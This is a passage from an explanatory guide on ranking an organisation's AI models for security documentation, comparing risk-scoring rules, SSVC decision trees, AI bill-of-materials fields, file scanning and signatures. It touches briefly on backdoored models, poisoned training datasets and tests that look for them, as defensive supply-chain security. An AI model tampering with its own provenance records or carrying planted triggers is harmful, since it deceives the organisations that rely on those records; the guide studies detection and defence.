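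These labels are correct for their purpose. The hiring model could discriminate against applicants even if no one attacks it, which is why lawmakers singled out hiring. The coding assistant does not make decisions about people's jobs or benefits, so it falls outside the main concern of both rules. Problems arise only when someone uses a label meant for one danger to rank a different one.

The two examples are extreme and don't show how often legal class and security importance differ. Small changes would narrow the gap. A hiring service would deserve a much higher security rank if it ran on a supplier's computers and connected to the whole personnel database. The coding assistant would deserve a lower one if the code repository accepted its changes only after a qualified person had reviewed them. Neither change would affect the hiring model's status under the AI Act. Because legal class can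 stay the same while the danger changes so much, it isn't a reliable guide to where an attacker could do the most damage.

The labels also apply to whole systems rather than the components they share, because the AI Act classifies a system by its use. If one base model supports both a high-risk hiring system and an unlabelled claims agent, searching for the high-risk label would lead the insurer to the right model, but the insurer might miss the claims agent.

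### How to use the labels

The insurer should record the legal deadline in a separate column and keep the security rank as it is, because the rank can't show when legally required work must be finished. If the technical documentation for the hiring model takes three months, the insurer has to start by early September 2027 to finish before 2 December. Until September, it can work on the coding assistant. Raising the rank of every regulated model would push dangerous but unregulated models down the list long before any deadline required it.

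Deadlines also help to obtain money and staff, because breaking the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The insurer already has to investigate the hiring model's training data and third-party components for Annex IV, so it can enter the same facts in an AI BOM with little extra effort.

The rules can also establish who is responsible for a model. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the whole system of managing models, and each model's owner to make sure the model is in the right tier and its inventory entry is accurate. OSFI wants even models with negligible risk to have an owner. An insurer outside these rules could adopt the same arrangement, so that someone is responsible for answering the security team's questions about a model. That person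 may know a lot about credit losses but nothing about pickle files, so a security specialist should still judge how an attacker could get in.

The insurer can borrow existing criteria. Portfolio size and number of customers are easy to measure, and banks will often have them on file. The OCC's factors are better suited to agents because they include permissions, autonomy and whether anyone can undo an action. A regulator's overall rating is harder to reuse because it may include complexity or the risk of breaking a rule. The insurer should take the facts behind the rating and judge what they would mean if an attacker controlled the model.

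## How are the criteria combined into one order?

Reviewers who judge consequence and likelihood separately give each model two ratings, which often differ. Tampering with a bank's own credit model can be very dangerous but difficult, while tampering with a model that a student has downloaded may be easy but almost harmless. To put all its models in one order, an organisation needs a rule for weighing the two ratings, and different rules can put different models at the top.

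Suppose a lender has ten models, and its reviewers score each from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) on both criteria. The last three columns show the results of three simple rules.

| Model | Consequence | Likelihood | Highest score | Weighted sum (60/40) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant with write access, from a re-uploaded model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Fraud detector, tuned from a public model | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.2 | 15 |
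| Document reader | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Customer-service agent on a hosted model | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Meeting summariser | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Text-embedding model used by six systems | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Credit scorer, built in-house | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Isolated research prototype of unknown origin | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Demand forecaster | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Marketing writer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |

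A text-embedding model turns passages into lists of numbers so that programs can compare the passages by meaning. Six systems use the model, including the fraud detector.

Ten models make 45 pairs. In 26 of them, one model scores at least as high as the other on both criteria and higher on one, so no sensible rule would rank it lower. The rules can order only the other 19 pairs differently, and 14 of those involve the credit scorer or the prototype. Choosing a rule therefore mostly means deciding where to rank models that score very high on one criterion and very low on the other.

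### Highest score and consequence alone

The simplest rule gives each model the higher of its two scores. The credit scorer, the fraud detector and the prototype then tie for first place with 5. This is a poor result, because a high likelihood of compromise matters only if the compromise would also do damage, and an attacker who controlled the isolated prototype would gain almost nothing.

Taking the highest score works better than averaging when all the scores measure damage. If a model could leak every customer's bank statements but can't make payments, averaging the scores for those two risks would understate the danger of the leak. The lender should give the model at least the consequence score it would get for the leak alone.

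The lender knows that its own staff built the credit scorer and that a stranger re-uploaded the model behind the coding assistant. Ranking by consequence alone ignores this and puts the credit scorer and the fraud detector first. A lender that knew nothing about where its models came from could reasonably start that way.

### Weighted sum

A weighted sum uses both scores and lets the lender decide how much each counts:

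score = w × consequence + (1 − w) × likelihood

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At 0.6, the fraud detector ranks first with a score of 4.2 and the coding assistant second with 4.0. They remain the top two for any weight between one third and three quarters, so the lender's managers don't need to debate whether to use 0.55 or 0.65. Above three quarters, the credit scorer overtakes the coding assistant. Below one third, the prototype overtakes the fraud detector.

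Adding scores lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another, which is how the prototype ties with the meeting summariser. There are also no established weights to copy. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), which describes a framework for scanning AI models, calls single scores "often too coarse" and proposes profiles that weight the categories of risk differently. It leaves designing and calibrating those profiles to future work.

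### Consequence times likelihood

Multiplying the scores keeps a model near the bottom if either score is very low. The coding assistant comes first with 16 and the fraud detector second with 15. The credit scorer, which tied for first by consequence alone, drops to a tie for seventh.

The embedding model scores only 6, because turning text into numbers does little damage by itself. But an attacker who controlled it might make fraudulent applications look ordinary to the fraud detector. If so, the embedding model, as a shared component, should inherit the fraud detector's consequence score of 5. That would raise its product to 5 × 3 = 15, equal to the fraud detector's.

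The standard formula for expected loss multiplies the probability of an event by its cost, which is correct when both are real quantities. The formula here looks like that one, but the lender's scores are not real probabilities or costs.

### Why multiplying the scores is unsound

Scores from 1 to 5 usually form an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without saying how far apart they are. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) has a typical one for version pinning. An organisation gets 0 if versions can change freely, 1 for partial pinning, 2 for pinning without verification and 3 for pinning with verification. A 2 is better than a 1, but nobody can say that it is twice as good. (High scores on this scale mean safety, so the lender would have to reverse them before using them for likelihood.)

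Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of professional information, compares multiplying ordinal ratings to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35, and finds the mistake in a risk table from the UK's aviation regulator. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises failure mode and effects analysis, a common method in safety engineering, for the same reason. Engineers using this method rate severity from 1 to 10, on a scale that runs from annoyances to the failure of safety functions, and then multiply that rating by others to get a "risk priority number".

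The mistake can change the order. Suppose a consequence score of 1 means a $1,000 loss and each further point multiplies the loss by ten, up to $10 million. Suppose also that a likelihood score of 1 means a 1% chance of compromise in a year and each further point doubles that chance, up to 16%.

| Model | Product of scores | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector | 15 | $10 million × 4% = $400,000 |
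| Credit scorer | 5 | $10 million × 1% = $100,000 |
| Coding assistant | 16 | $1 million × 8% = $80,000 |
| Customer-service agent | 8 | $1 million × 2% = $20,000 |
| Document reader | 9 | $100,000 × 4% = $4,000 |
| Prototype | 5 | $1,000 × 16% = $160 |

The credit scorer is now second and the coding assistant third. The credit scorer and the prototype have the same product, though the expected loss of one is 625 times that of the other.

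With scales like these, adding the scores is sounder than multiplying them. Each extra point multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor, so the scores behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original quantities. The weights should be proportional to the logarithms of the two factors. Since log 10 is 1 and log 2 is about 0.3, consequence gets a weight of 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.77. The resulting weighted sum puts all ten models in the same order as their expected losses.

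The direction of the numbering can also change the ranking. A review of 30 industry papers found that rankings could reverse depending on whether high or low numbers meant high risk, according to a summary published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). The lender's ranking also changes, even though the models stay the same, if 1 is the worst score and 5 the best. The coding assistant then gets 2 × 2 = 4 and the fraud detector 1 × 3 = 3. The lowest product now marks the greatest risk, so the fraud detector moves into first place. The credit scorer and the prototype, at 5 each, move up to joint third.

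### Cox's critique and the replies

Many organisations put the two ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with consequence along one side, likelihood along the other and a priority in each cell. Multiplying the scores is one way to fill in the cells. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed such grids mathematically and concluded that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

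Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood tends to fall as consequence rises, because choosing at random would give better results. In a simple two-by-two matrix, both quantities run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk is "medium" if one of its two ratings is high and "low" if neither is, and its actual size is the product of the two quantities. If the quantities always add up to 0.75, a risk of 0.4 and 0.35 is "low", with a product of 0.14, while a risk of 0.6 and 0.15 is "medium", with a product of only 0.09. Every "low" risk in this example is larger than every "medium" one, so a manager who trusted the labels would get every comparison between a "low" and a "medium" risk wrong, while choosing at random would be right about half the time.

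Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, describes such negative correlations as quite common. They seem plausible for AI models too, because organisations tend to take more care with the models they consider important. The lender's scores have a weak negative correlation of about −0.24.

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that matrices have many limitations but finds them useful in workshops because they encourage discussion and make priorities somewhat more consistent. He thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating itself. He also objects that critics study badly defined matrices in isolation from the information people put into them, so their findings don't reflect real-world results.

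The second reply partly answers the 10% figure, since a lender doesn't pick its models at random. But it doesn't justify multiplying the scores, because however carefully reviewers choose them, the order can still change depending on which end of the scale is numbered 1. Discussion does help, but a team can discuss its models just as well without multiplying anything. Cox's conclusion is milder than his article's title suggests. He advises using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them.

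For documentation, a small error in the order usually does little harm. If the coding assistant should have been second, the fraud detector's record arrives a few weeks late. Errors matter more near the cut-off, where they determine whether a model gets a detailed record. The lender can reduce them by defining each score as a range of dollars or probabilities where it has a basis for doing so, and then multiplying those values instead of the scores.

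### Decision trees and SSVC

A decision tree combines the criteria without arithmetic. A reviewer answers a few questions about each item, and each combination of answers leads to an outcome chosen in advance.

A well-developed example is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method for deciding how urgently to deal with a software vulnerability. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in collaboration with CISA in 2019. The two then developed a version for US government bodies and critical infrastructure. In its guide to that version, CISA (2022) sets out five decision points:

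- **Exploitation:** "active" if there is reliable evidence of real attacks, "public PoC" (proof of concept) if a way to exploit the flaw is publicly known, otherwise "none".
- **Automatable:** "yes" if an attacker could reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them.
- **Technical impact:** "total" if the attacker gains full control of the software or all the information on the system, otherwise "partial".
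- **Mission prevalence:** "essential" if the component directly provides an essential function, "support" if it only supports such functions for two or more organisations, otherwise "minimal".
- **Public well-being impact:** "minimal", "material" or "irreversible" harm, which can be physical, environmental, financial or psychological.

The last two criteria combine into a single rating. It is high if the component is essential or the harm irreversible, low if both answers are "minimal", and medium otherwise. This takes the higher of the two ratings, which is reasonable because both measure damage.

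| Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact | Low mission and well-being | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track |
| None | No | Total | Track | Track | Track* |
| None | Yes | Either | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public PoC | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track* |
| Public PoC | No | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Public PoC | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
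| Public PoC | Yes | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active | No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Active | Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

"Track" means fixing the vulnerability within the usual time for updates, and the starred version adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders as well and fixing it as soon as possible.

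Suppose a researcher publishes a way to take full control of the library that loads the lender's fraud detector. The attack is hard to automate, and the lender considers fraud detection essential. The answers "public PoC", "no", "total" and "high" lead to Attend. If criminals start using the attack, the first answer changes to "active" and the outcome to Act.

The lender can't simply run its ten models through this tree, because SSVC sorts known vulnerabilities and most models don't have one. Nearly every answer about exploitation would be "none", and only active exploitation can lead to Act. CISA's version also has no "unknown" answer, so analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence. There is very little such evidence for compromised AI models, so a provisional tier is safer when a fact is missing.

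CISA refers organisations with different missions to other decision trees, and the lender can write its own. *What is SSVC?*, from CERT/CC, the Software Engineering Institute's vulnerability coordination centre, requires every decision point and outcome to be explainable to a non-expert. The lender's tree could need only two questions. In this version, the embedding model has inherited a consequence score of 5.

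| Consequence | Likelihood | Outcome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 3–5 | Document now | Coding assistant, fraud detector, embedding model |
| 4–5 | 1–2 | Document next | Credit scorer, customer-service agent |
| 1–3 | 4–5 | Scan or keep isolated; no AI BOM yet | Prototype |
| 1–3 | 1–3 | Keep the short record | Document reader, meeting summariser, demand forecaster, marketing writer |

The tree uses only the order of the scores, so the objection to multiplying them doesn't apply. It also gives the prototype a task that suits it, whereas a single number can only change its place in the documentation queue. However, the tree doesn't rank models within a group, and a one-point difference can decide which group a model joins. The document reader, at (3, 3), would move from the bottom group to the top one if its consequence score rose to 4.

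### Risk reduced per hour of work

None of these rules considers how much work a model needs. CISA records how hard a vulnerability is to fix, for instance, but the difficulty doesn't change its priority. For documentation, the effort can vary so much that it should affect the order:

priority = reduction in risk ÷ hours of work

Suppose documenting the coding assistant would take 40 hours, because someone must trace who re-uploaded its model and from what source. The fraud detector would take 20 hours and the embedding model 10. If a detailed record removes the same share of each model's risk, the lender can compare the models by dividing each one's product by its hours.

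| Model | Product | Hours | Product per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, with inherited consequence | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Fraud detector | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Coding assistant | 16 | 40 | 0.4 |

The embedding model now comes first and the coding assistant last. With 10 hours of work a week, the lender would finish the embedding model after one week, the fraud detector after three and the coding assistant after seven. If it ranked the models by the product of their scores alone, it would finish the coding assistant after four weeks, the fraud detector after six and the embedding model after seven. Multiplying each model's score by the weeks until it is finished gives a total of 172 for the first order and 259 for the second. These totals still depend on multiplied scores, but dividing the expected losses from the dollar example by the hours of work gives the same order.

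Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, tested this idea in simulations. Choosing projects by simple formulas such as probability times impact achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible for the same money. Choosing by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except with the smallest budgets. These simulations used known numbers and projects that did not affect each other, whereas the lender's estimates of risk and hours will be rougher.

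When few hours are available, ranking by points per hour can go wrong because a short project can leave too little time for a more valuable one. Suppose the lender has finished the embedding model and has 20 hours left, and the credit scorer would take five. At 5 ÷ 5 = 1 point per hour, the credit scorer ranks ahead of the fraud detector. Doing it first leaves 15 hours, which is not enough to finish the fraud detector, so the lender completes a model worth 5 points instead of one worth 15. With so few models, someone can check the combinations by hand.

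Detailed records remove a larger share of the risk for some components than for others. If the supplier of the customer-service agent refuses to disclose anything about its model, 20 hours of requests may still leave many blanks in the record. The lender could estimate a record's yearly benefit by multiplying the yearly chance of compromise by the loss per day and the number of days the record would save. With a 4% chance, a loss of $20,000 a day and five days saved, the record would be worth $4,000 a year. If it took 20 hours to produce, that would be $200 per hour of work in the first year, not counting time spent on updates. The lender could stop producing detailed records once this hourly value fell below the cost of an hour's work.

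Dependencies between models also complicate the ranking. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that working down a priority list fails to give the greatest reduction in risk when the benefits of different activities are uncertain and correlated. He recommends choosing the best combination of activities, as an investor does with a portfolio. The benefits of documenting the embedding model and the fraud detector are correlated because part of the fraud detector's risk comes through the embedding model. If documenting the embedding model dealt with half of the fraud detector's risk, the fraud detector would have 7.5 points left, or 0.375 per hour, and the coding assistant, at 0.4, would be next.

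To find the best combination for 200 models, the lender would have to estimate how each record affects the value of the others, and it has no good source for those estimates. It is much easier to rescore the related models whenever the lender finishes documenting a shared component, and this catches the most obvious cases.

### Where to draw the line

An order doesn't determine how many models to document first. VentureBeat's advice to start with the top 20% would mean two of the lender's ten models. But once the embedding model inherits its higher score, the three highest products are 16, 15 and 15, so the lender would have to leave out one of the two models tied at 15.

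The number of models a percentage selects also depends on how many harmless models are on the list. If the lender added 40 experimental models that each scored 1 on both criteria, 20% would mean ten models, and those would be the original ten, including the marketing writer. The lender would document five times as many models, although the danger had hardly changed.

A fixed number avoids that problem but doesn't vary with the size of the organisation. In the Security Magazine column *AIBOMs*, Nigro (2026) suggests finding the 5 to 10 highest-risk AI deployments in the first 30 days and generating initial AI BOMs for them. That would cover at least half of this lender's models, but only 2.5 to 5% of deployments at an organisation with 200. The number makes sense as a first month's work, which is how Nigro uses it.

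With a threshold, the lender documents every model that is risky enough, however many there are. A threshold of 12 would select the coding assistant, the fraud detector and the embedding model, whether or not the 40 experiments are counted. Any threshold from 10 to 15 would give the same result, because the next model scores 9. But a threshold may select more models than the staff can document. A hospital, for example, might have 80 models above its threshold and one person to document them.

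A fixed budget of hours limits the work but may leave dangerous models undocumented. With 40 hours, the lender could finish only the coding assistant if it documented the models with the highest product first. If it ranked them by product per hour instead, it could finish the embedding model and the fraud detector in 30 hours and spend the other ten starting on the coding assistant.

The lender should use both the threshold and the budget. The threshold determines which models need a detailed record, and the budget determines how many get one this quarter. Managers can then see how many models still need a record, which gives them a reason to provide more hours. If the lender used only a percentage, it could document its 20% and report the job as finished even though a model just below the cutoff was still dangerous.

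### Do small changes in the scores alter the top group?

One careful reviewer may give a model a 3 and another may give it a 4. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), another article on Eight to Late, cites research showing that people understand verbal ratings very differently, even with guidance on what the words mean. It also cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If the same share of scores were 3 or 4 on each criterion, independently of the other, about 112 of 200 models would score 3 or 4 on both, and their products could only be 9, 12 or 16. Changing one score from 3 to 4 could then move a model past dozens of others.

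The lender can test its ranking in a spreadsheet by raising and lowering each score by one point, one at a time, and noting which models enter or leave the top group. With the embedding model at (5, 3), the top three by product stay the same after every such change. None of them can fall below 10, which is still above the document reader's 9, and no other model can rise above 12.

Their order is less stable. If the fraud detector's likelihood rises to 4, its product becomes 20 and it moves into first place. If the coding assistant loses a point on either score, it drops to third. The lender can therefore be fairly confident about which three models to document, but shouldn't hold a meeting to decide which is riskiest. The hours are a better basis for choosing which of the three to document first.

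The two-question tree does worse on the same test. One extra point for likelihood would move the customer-service agent into the top group, and one point less would remove the fraud detector from it. The two scoring formulas that Dutta and Moharir compared had a similar problem with labels. If one point could move a model to another group, the lender should have a second person review the model and the facts behind its score.

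Changing scores by one point doesn't test judgements that move a score by more than that. The embedding model is in the top group only because it inherited a consequence score of 5. With its original score of 2, its product would be 6. An engineer can settle whether the higher score is right by testing whether the fraud detector still catches known frauds when given altered embeddings.

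## What should be recorded for the top-ranked models, and can it be obtained?

The lender can be fairly confident that its coding assistant, fraud detector and embedding model should be documented first, but it still has to decide what to record about them. The G7 list doesn't rank its elements by importance, and completing every element for all three models would take time needed to document the next ones.

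One way to choose fields is by the questions they would answer during an attack. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory came to this view after trying a long questionnaire on real models. Their paper, *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, recommends tying each question to a type of attack and explaining why the reviewer asks it, what a good answer looks like and what to do with the answer. For example, a question about where datasets came from relates to data poisoning. A field can wait if nobody can name an attack it would help with.

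### Three depths of record

The lender could keep records at three levels of detail, each including everything in the one before. No standard prescribes this scheme, and the intervals are only suggestions.

| | Short record | Core AI BOM | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | All ten | Credit scorer, customer-service agent | Coding assistant, fraud detector, embedding model |
| Contents | The nine inventory fields | Adds hashes, sources and parents of the model and its datasets | Adds the history of the data, test results and signatures |
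| Who fills it in | The model's owner | Engineers, starting from a generator's output | Engineers, with help from the publisher or supplier |
| Who checks it | Security team, on a sample | Another engineer, who recomputes hashes and opens links | A security specialist who had no part in compiling it |
| When to refresh it | When the owner, use or permissions change, and at least yearly | With each new version, and at least every six months | Before each change goes live, and at least quarterly |

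Changes to a model or its supply are a better trigger for updating its record than fixed dates, because a quarterly check could find a change three months too late. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, the law firm Foley's advice to manufacturers, calls for an update after retraining, a change to important datasets, a switch of components or a change in how the supplier delivers updates.

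For the core AI BOM, the lender can use the fields that Friedman and Leiserson consider useful and achievable today. They list nine fields for a model and nine for a dataset, to go with an ordinary SBOM of the system.

| Field | Question it answers in an emergency |
|---|---|
| File hash | Are we running the altered version? |
| Model's name, version and identifiers | Does this warning concern one of our models? |
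| Model's supplier and origin | Who gave us the file, and who made it? |
| Model's lineage | Could it have inherited a back door? |
| Dataset's name, version and hash | Did we train on the poisoned release? |
| Dataset's location | Could someone have replaced the data at that address? |
| Dataset's supplier and creator | Who could have tampered with the data before we got it? |
| Sensitivity of the data | What could leak if an attacker extracts training examples? |
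| Licences | May we modify the model to repair it? |
| Supporting documents | Where can we find test results and known limits? |

A dataset that changes every day may need a time stamp instead of a version number, and a hash is awkward to compute for a huge dataset or a shared folder of documents. If the lender computes a model's hash from a file that someone has already altered, the altered file will pass every later check. The lender should therefore take the hash from the publisher's own site and have the application check the file against it each time the model loads.

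Friedman and Leiserson set aside other fields because organisations can't yet record them consistently. Four of these concern datasets.

| Harder field | Question it answers | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Could outsiders have planted examples? | Later users may not know the sources or be able to verify them |
| Dataset lineage | Does poisoned data from an older dataset survive in this one? | Each earlier dataset has its own problems of naming and versioning |
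| Processing history | Would cleaning have removed planted examples? | Terms vary, and later users may know nothing of earlier cleaning |
| Country of origin | Does a ban on data from one country affect us? | Many datasets mix sources from several countries |

They also want more discussion before anyone standardises the field for a model's intended uses. Common definitions matter when thousands of companies exchange records that software has to read, but the lender can fill in this field without them. It has three models in its top group, and its own staff will read the records, so a paragraph of plain text will do. The team that tuned the fraud detector could describe the tuning data in an afternoon, but it will have much more trouble describing the data used to train the public base model.

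### How complete are the records that tools generate?

An engineer documenting a public model would normally start with an AI BOM generator. Erfan and colleagues tried one on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool comes from the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a software security non-profit. It collects what it can from a model's page and files, writes the AI BOM in CycloneDX format and scores it out of 100.

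The score adds up five categories, each with its own weight:

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × weight

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 82% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |
| External references | 10 | 68% |

These averages give about 57 points. The tool then deducts 10% if a record lacks two or three critical fields, 20% if it lacks four or more, and a further 5% if it lacks at least five important fields. After deductions, the average was 54.3. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, so no model came close to a complete record.

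The average is misleading in two ways. First, the required fields, such as format and serial number, describe the AI BOM document itself and are filled in by the generator, so every record starts with 20 points that don't reflect how well the publisher documented the model. Second, almost every record contained a description, but only 211 of them (0.22%) had more than placeholder text.

Some fields, including intended use and information about training, were absent from all 97,940 records. Publishers commonly describe intended use on model cards, so its absence from every record is probably due more to the generator than to the publishers. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may have influenced which fields appeared.

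The results for individual fields are more useful than the total.

| Field | Share of records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Download location | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a version-control repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |

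For security, the missing datasets matter most. About six in ten records name no dataset, so they can't help identify the models affected by a poisoned one. Among models that link to a research paper, 65% name a dataset, compared with 35% of the others. The lender could therefore estimate fewer hours for models with a paper, since they will probably require less searching. The field-by-field results include no figures for file hashes or parent models, so a good score doesn't show that a record contains the most useful parts of the core AI BOM.

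A good score doesn't show that a model is safe, either. The top score went to 269 models, many of them converted or compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. Re-uploaded copies like these deserve a higher likelihood rating. The lender's coding assistant runs on such a copy, so its AI BOM could look better than average.

A different generator might also give a different record. Generators for ordinary software often produce different SBOMs from the same input because they read files and trace dependencies differently. In November 2024, CISA and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute set out to examine these differences (Livesay, 2024, *CISA, Carnegie Mellon launch SBOM harmonization project comparing transparency processes*). Anchore, one of the participants, says the organisers chose eight software projects, from web applications to C++ libraries, and asked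 toolmakers to produce SBOMs for them. The Software Engineering Institute says in *Getting Your Software Supply Chain In Tune with SBOM Harmonization* (2025) that such differences can undermine confidence in a product's quality and security.

The lender should use the same generator and settings for successive records of a model, because otherwise it may mistake a difference between generators for a change in the model. For the three models in the top group, it could also run a second generator once to look for anything the usual one misses.

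### Testing the model instead of asking about it

In two pilots, the Johns Hopkins researchers tried filling the gaps in generated records by hand, but they gave this up as a way to judge security.

The first pilot, called Smurf, developed an AI BOM with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. The pilot concluded that a complete record did not mean anyone understood the model's security. Many entries repeated publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the fields by hand took too much work to continue at scale.

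In the second pilot, the researchers tried the AI BOM on the laboratory's internal platform for language models and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required facts that the publisher had not released. The researchers accepted "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer and recorded a source and confidence level for every other answer. They also recommended separate questions for the organisation that develops a model and the one that runs it. The lender, for example, can describe how it patches its servers but not how Meta filtered the training data.

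For the third pilot, they built the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which replaces most questions with tests of the model's files. AIRS has 41 fields, of which only eight are mandatory:

- the model's name
- its identifier
- its version
- its licence
- a hash of every file
- a policy on which file formats may load
- a scan for unsafe formats
- the result of enforcing the policy when the model loads

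The optional fields include adapter hashes, statistics on the model's parameters, and tests for back doors. Filling these in is a better use of a reviewer's time than most of the questionnaire, because the lender can run the tests itself and repeat them after every update.

The researchers tested AIRS on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. AIRS accepted the genuine file, blocked one in an unsafe format and rejected one in which they had changed a single byte. These results show that the basic checks work, although a format check and a hash comparison should catch such cases easily.

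The test of the model's behaviour was much weaker. It looked for signs of contaminated training data in the probabilities the model assigned to particular passages. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.646 on contaminated material and 0.512 in a control test, with a sample of 30. The researchers treat such results as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for accepting a model.

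AIRS covers only language models, and the researchers have run the automated tests on just one. It also leaves out tools and permissions, so a clean AIRS report on the coding assistant would need to come with a list of what the assistant can change.

### What a signature proves

A hash protects a model file only if the record containing the hash is also safe, because an attacker who can replace both will leave no mismatch to find. To address this, the publisher can use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the record. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the record has changed.

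*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the whole chain behind a model. The training data, training code, weights and configuration each have a signed hash, and the record for the weights links to the data and code that produced them. If someone finds a flaw in a training library, the lender can follow the links to every model trained with it. A dataset altered after its owner signed it will no longer match its hash.

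But a signature shows only that whoever held the key vouched for exactly this file or record. It doesn't show that the contents are true or harmless, or that the key was still under its owner's control. If the publisher of the fraud detector's base model unknowingly collected 250 poisoned web pages before signing the dataset, every hash would match and every signature would be valid, but the model could still have a back door. Safronov and colleagues state that "trusted" does not have to mean "secure", and their scheme relies on honest data providers and signers.

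They also leave open how to withdraw the signature from a dataset that turns out to be poisoned and how to warn everyone who relied on it. They plan to study this, perhaps drawing on how website certificates work.

The other problem is the size of training datasets, which can reach petabytes (millions of gigabytes). Safronov and colleagues suggest checking a sample of the data blocks. If an attacker has altered 250 blocks and the lender checks a random 1% of all blocks, the chance of catching at least one altered block is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the attacker fits all the changes into one block, the chance is only 1%. Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread damage but is likely to miss a small, deliberate change.

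A signed record would be more believable if the developer couldn't write it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform built on this idea. The developer chooses a fixed workflow, and the platform trains the model in a sealed environment, hashes the dataset and the finished model, and signs the AI BOM. It adds an in-toto attestation, a signed statement of the steps that produced the model. Developers can't run their own code, because they could use it to falsify the record. This restriction makes the evidence stronger but limits the platform to approved TensorFlow workflows for classification (sorting things into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). The lender might be able to retrain its credit scorer this way, but the platform couldn't produce a coding assistant.

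*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, a paper led by Petar Radanliev of Oxford, takes a less restrictive approach. Its software records the components an AI program loads as it runs and hashes the model, the software environment and the output. If it can't verify a component, it flags the component and marks the whole record as partially attested. This is less misleading than a record that appears validly signed but doesn't disclose its gaps.

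In its developers' own controlled and partly simulated tests on 17 data-science workflows, the system cut the analyst's time for each round of checking from 110 minutes to 41. It also matched software components to known vulnerabilities with 96.2% precision and 91.4% recall, so about 4% of its matches were wrong and it missed about 9% of the vulnerabilities it should have found. These results suggest that automation can save time on in-house models. They don't show that the system would find a back door, because it matches components only to published software flaws.

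If the publisher of a public model doesn't sign anything, the lender can sign its own record once the security specialist has checked it. The signature will let the lender detect later changes to the record, but it won't make the publisher's statements any more reliable.

### When the supplier will not disclose

These tests and signatures help little when the customer never receives the model's files. The insurer's coding assistant, which can change live software without approval, ranks first for security but runs on a hosted model, so the insurer can record little more than the supplier's name, the product's name and perhaps a version.

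The quickest remedy is to tighten the limits on the assistant's access, which doesn't require anything from the supplier. The insurer can set its code repository to reject any change that a qualified person hasn't reviewed, and remove the assistant's access to passwords and to programs it doesn't need. These limits reduce the damage a compromised model could do, so the missing fields matter less.

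However, if the assistant makes 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes ten hours of a reviewer's time every day. If only eight of the changes affect claims payment, the insurer could review just those in two hours and keep the assistant's other work in systems that have no route to payments.

The insurer should note each question that the supplier declined to answer, with the date and the reply. It can also record many useful facts without the supplier's help, such as the version label returned with each answer, the data it sent and the changes the assistant made. If the supplier later announces that attackers controlled the model from 3 to 9 May, the insurer can find and undo every change from that week. For this purpose, a good log is more useful than a full account of the training data.

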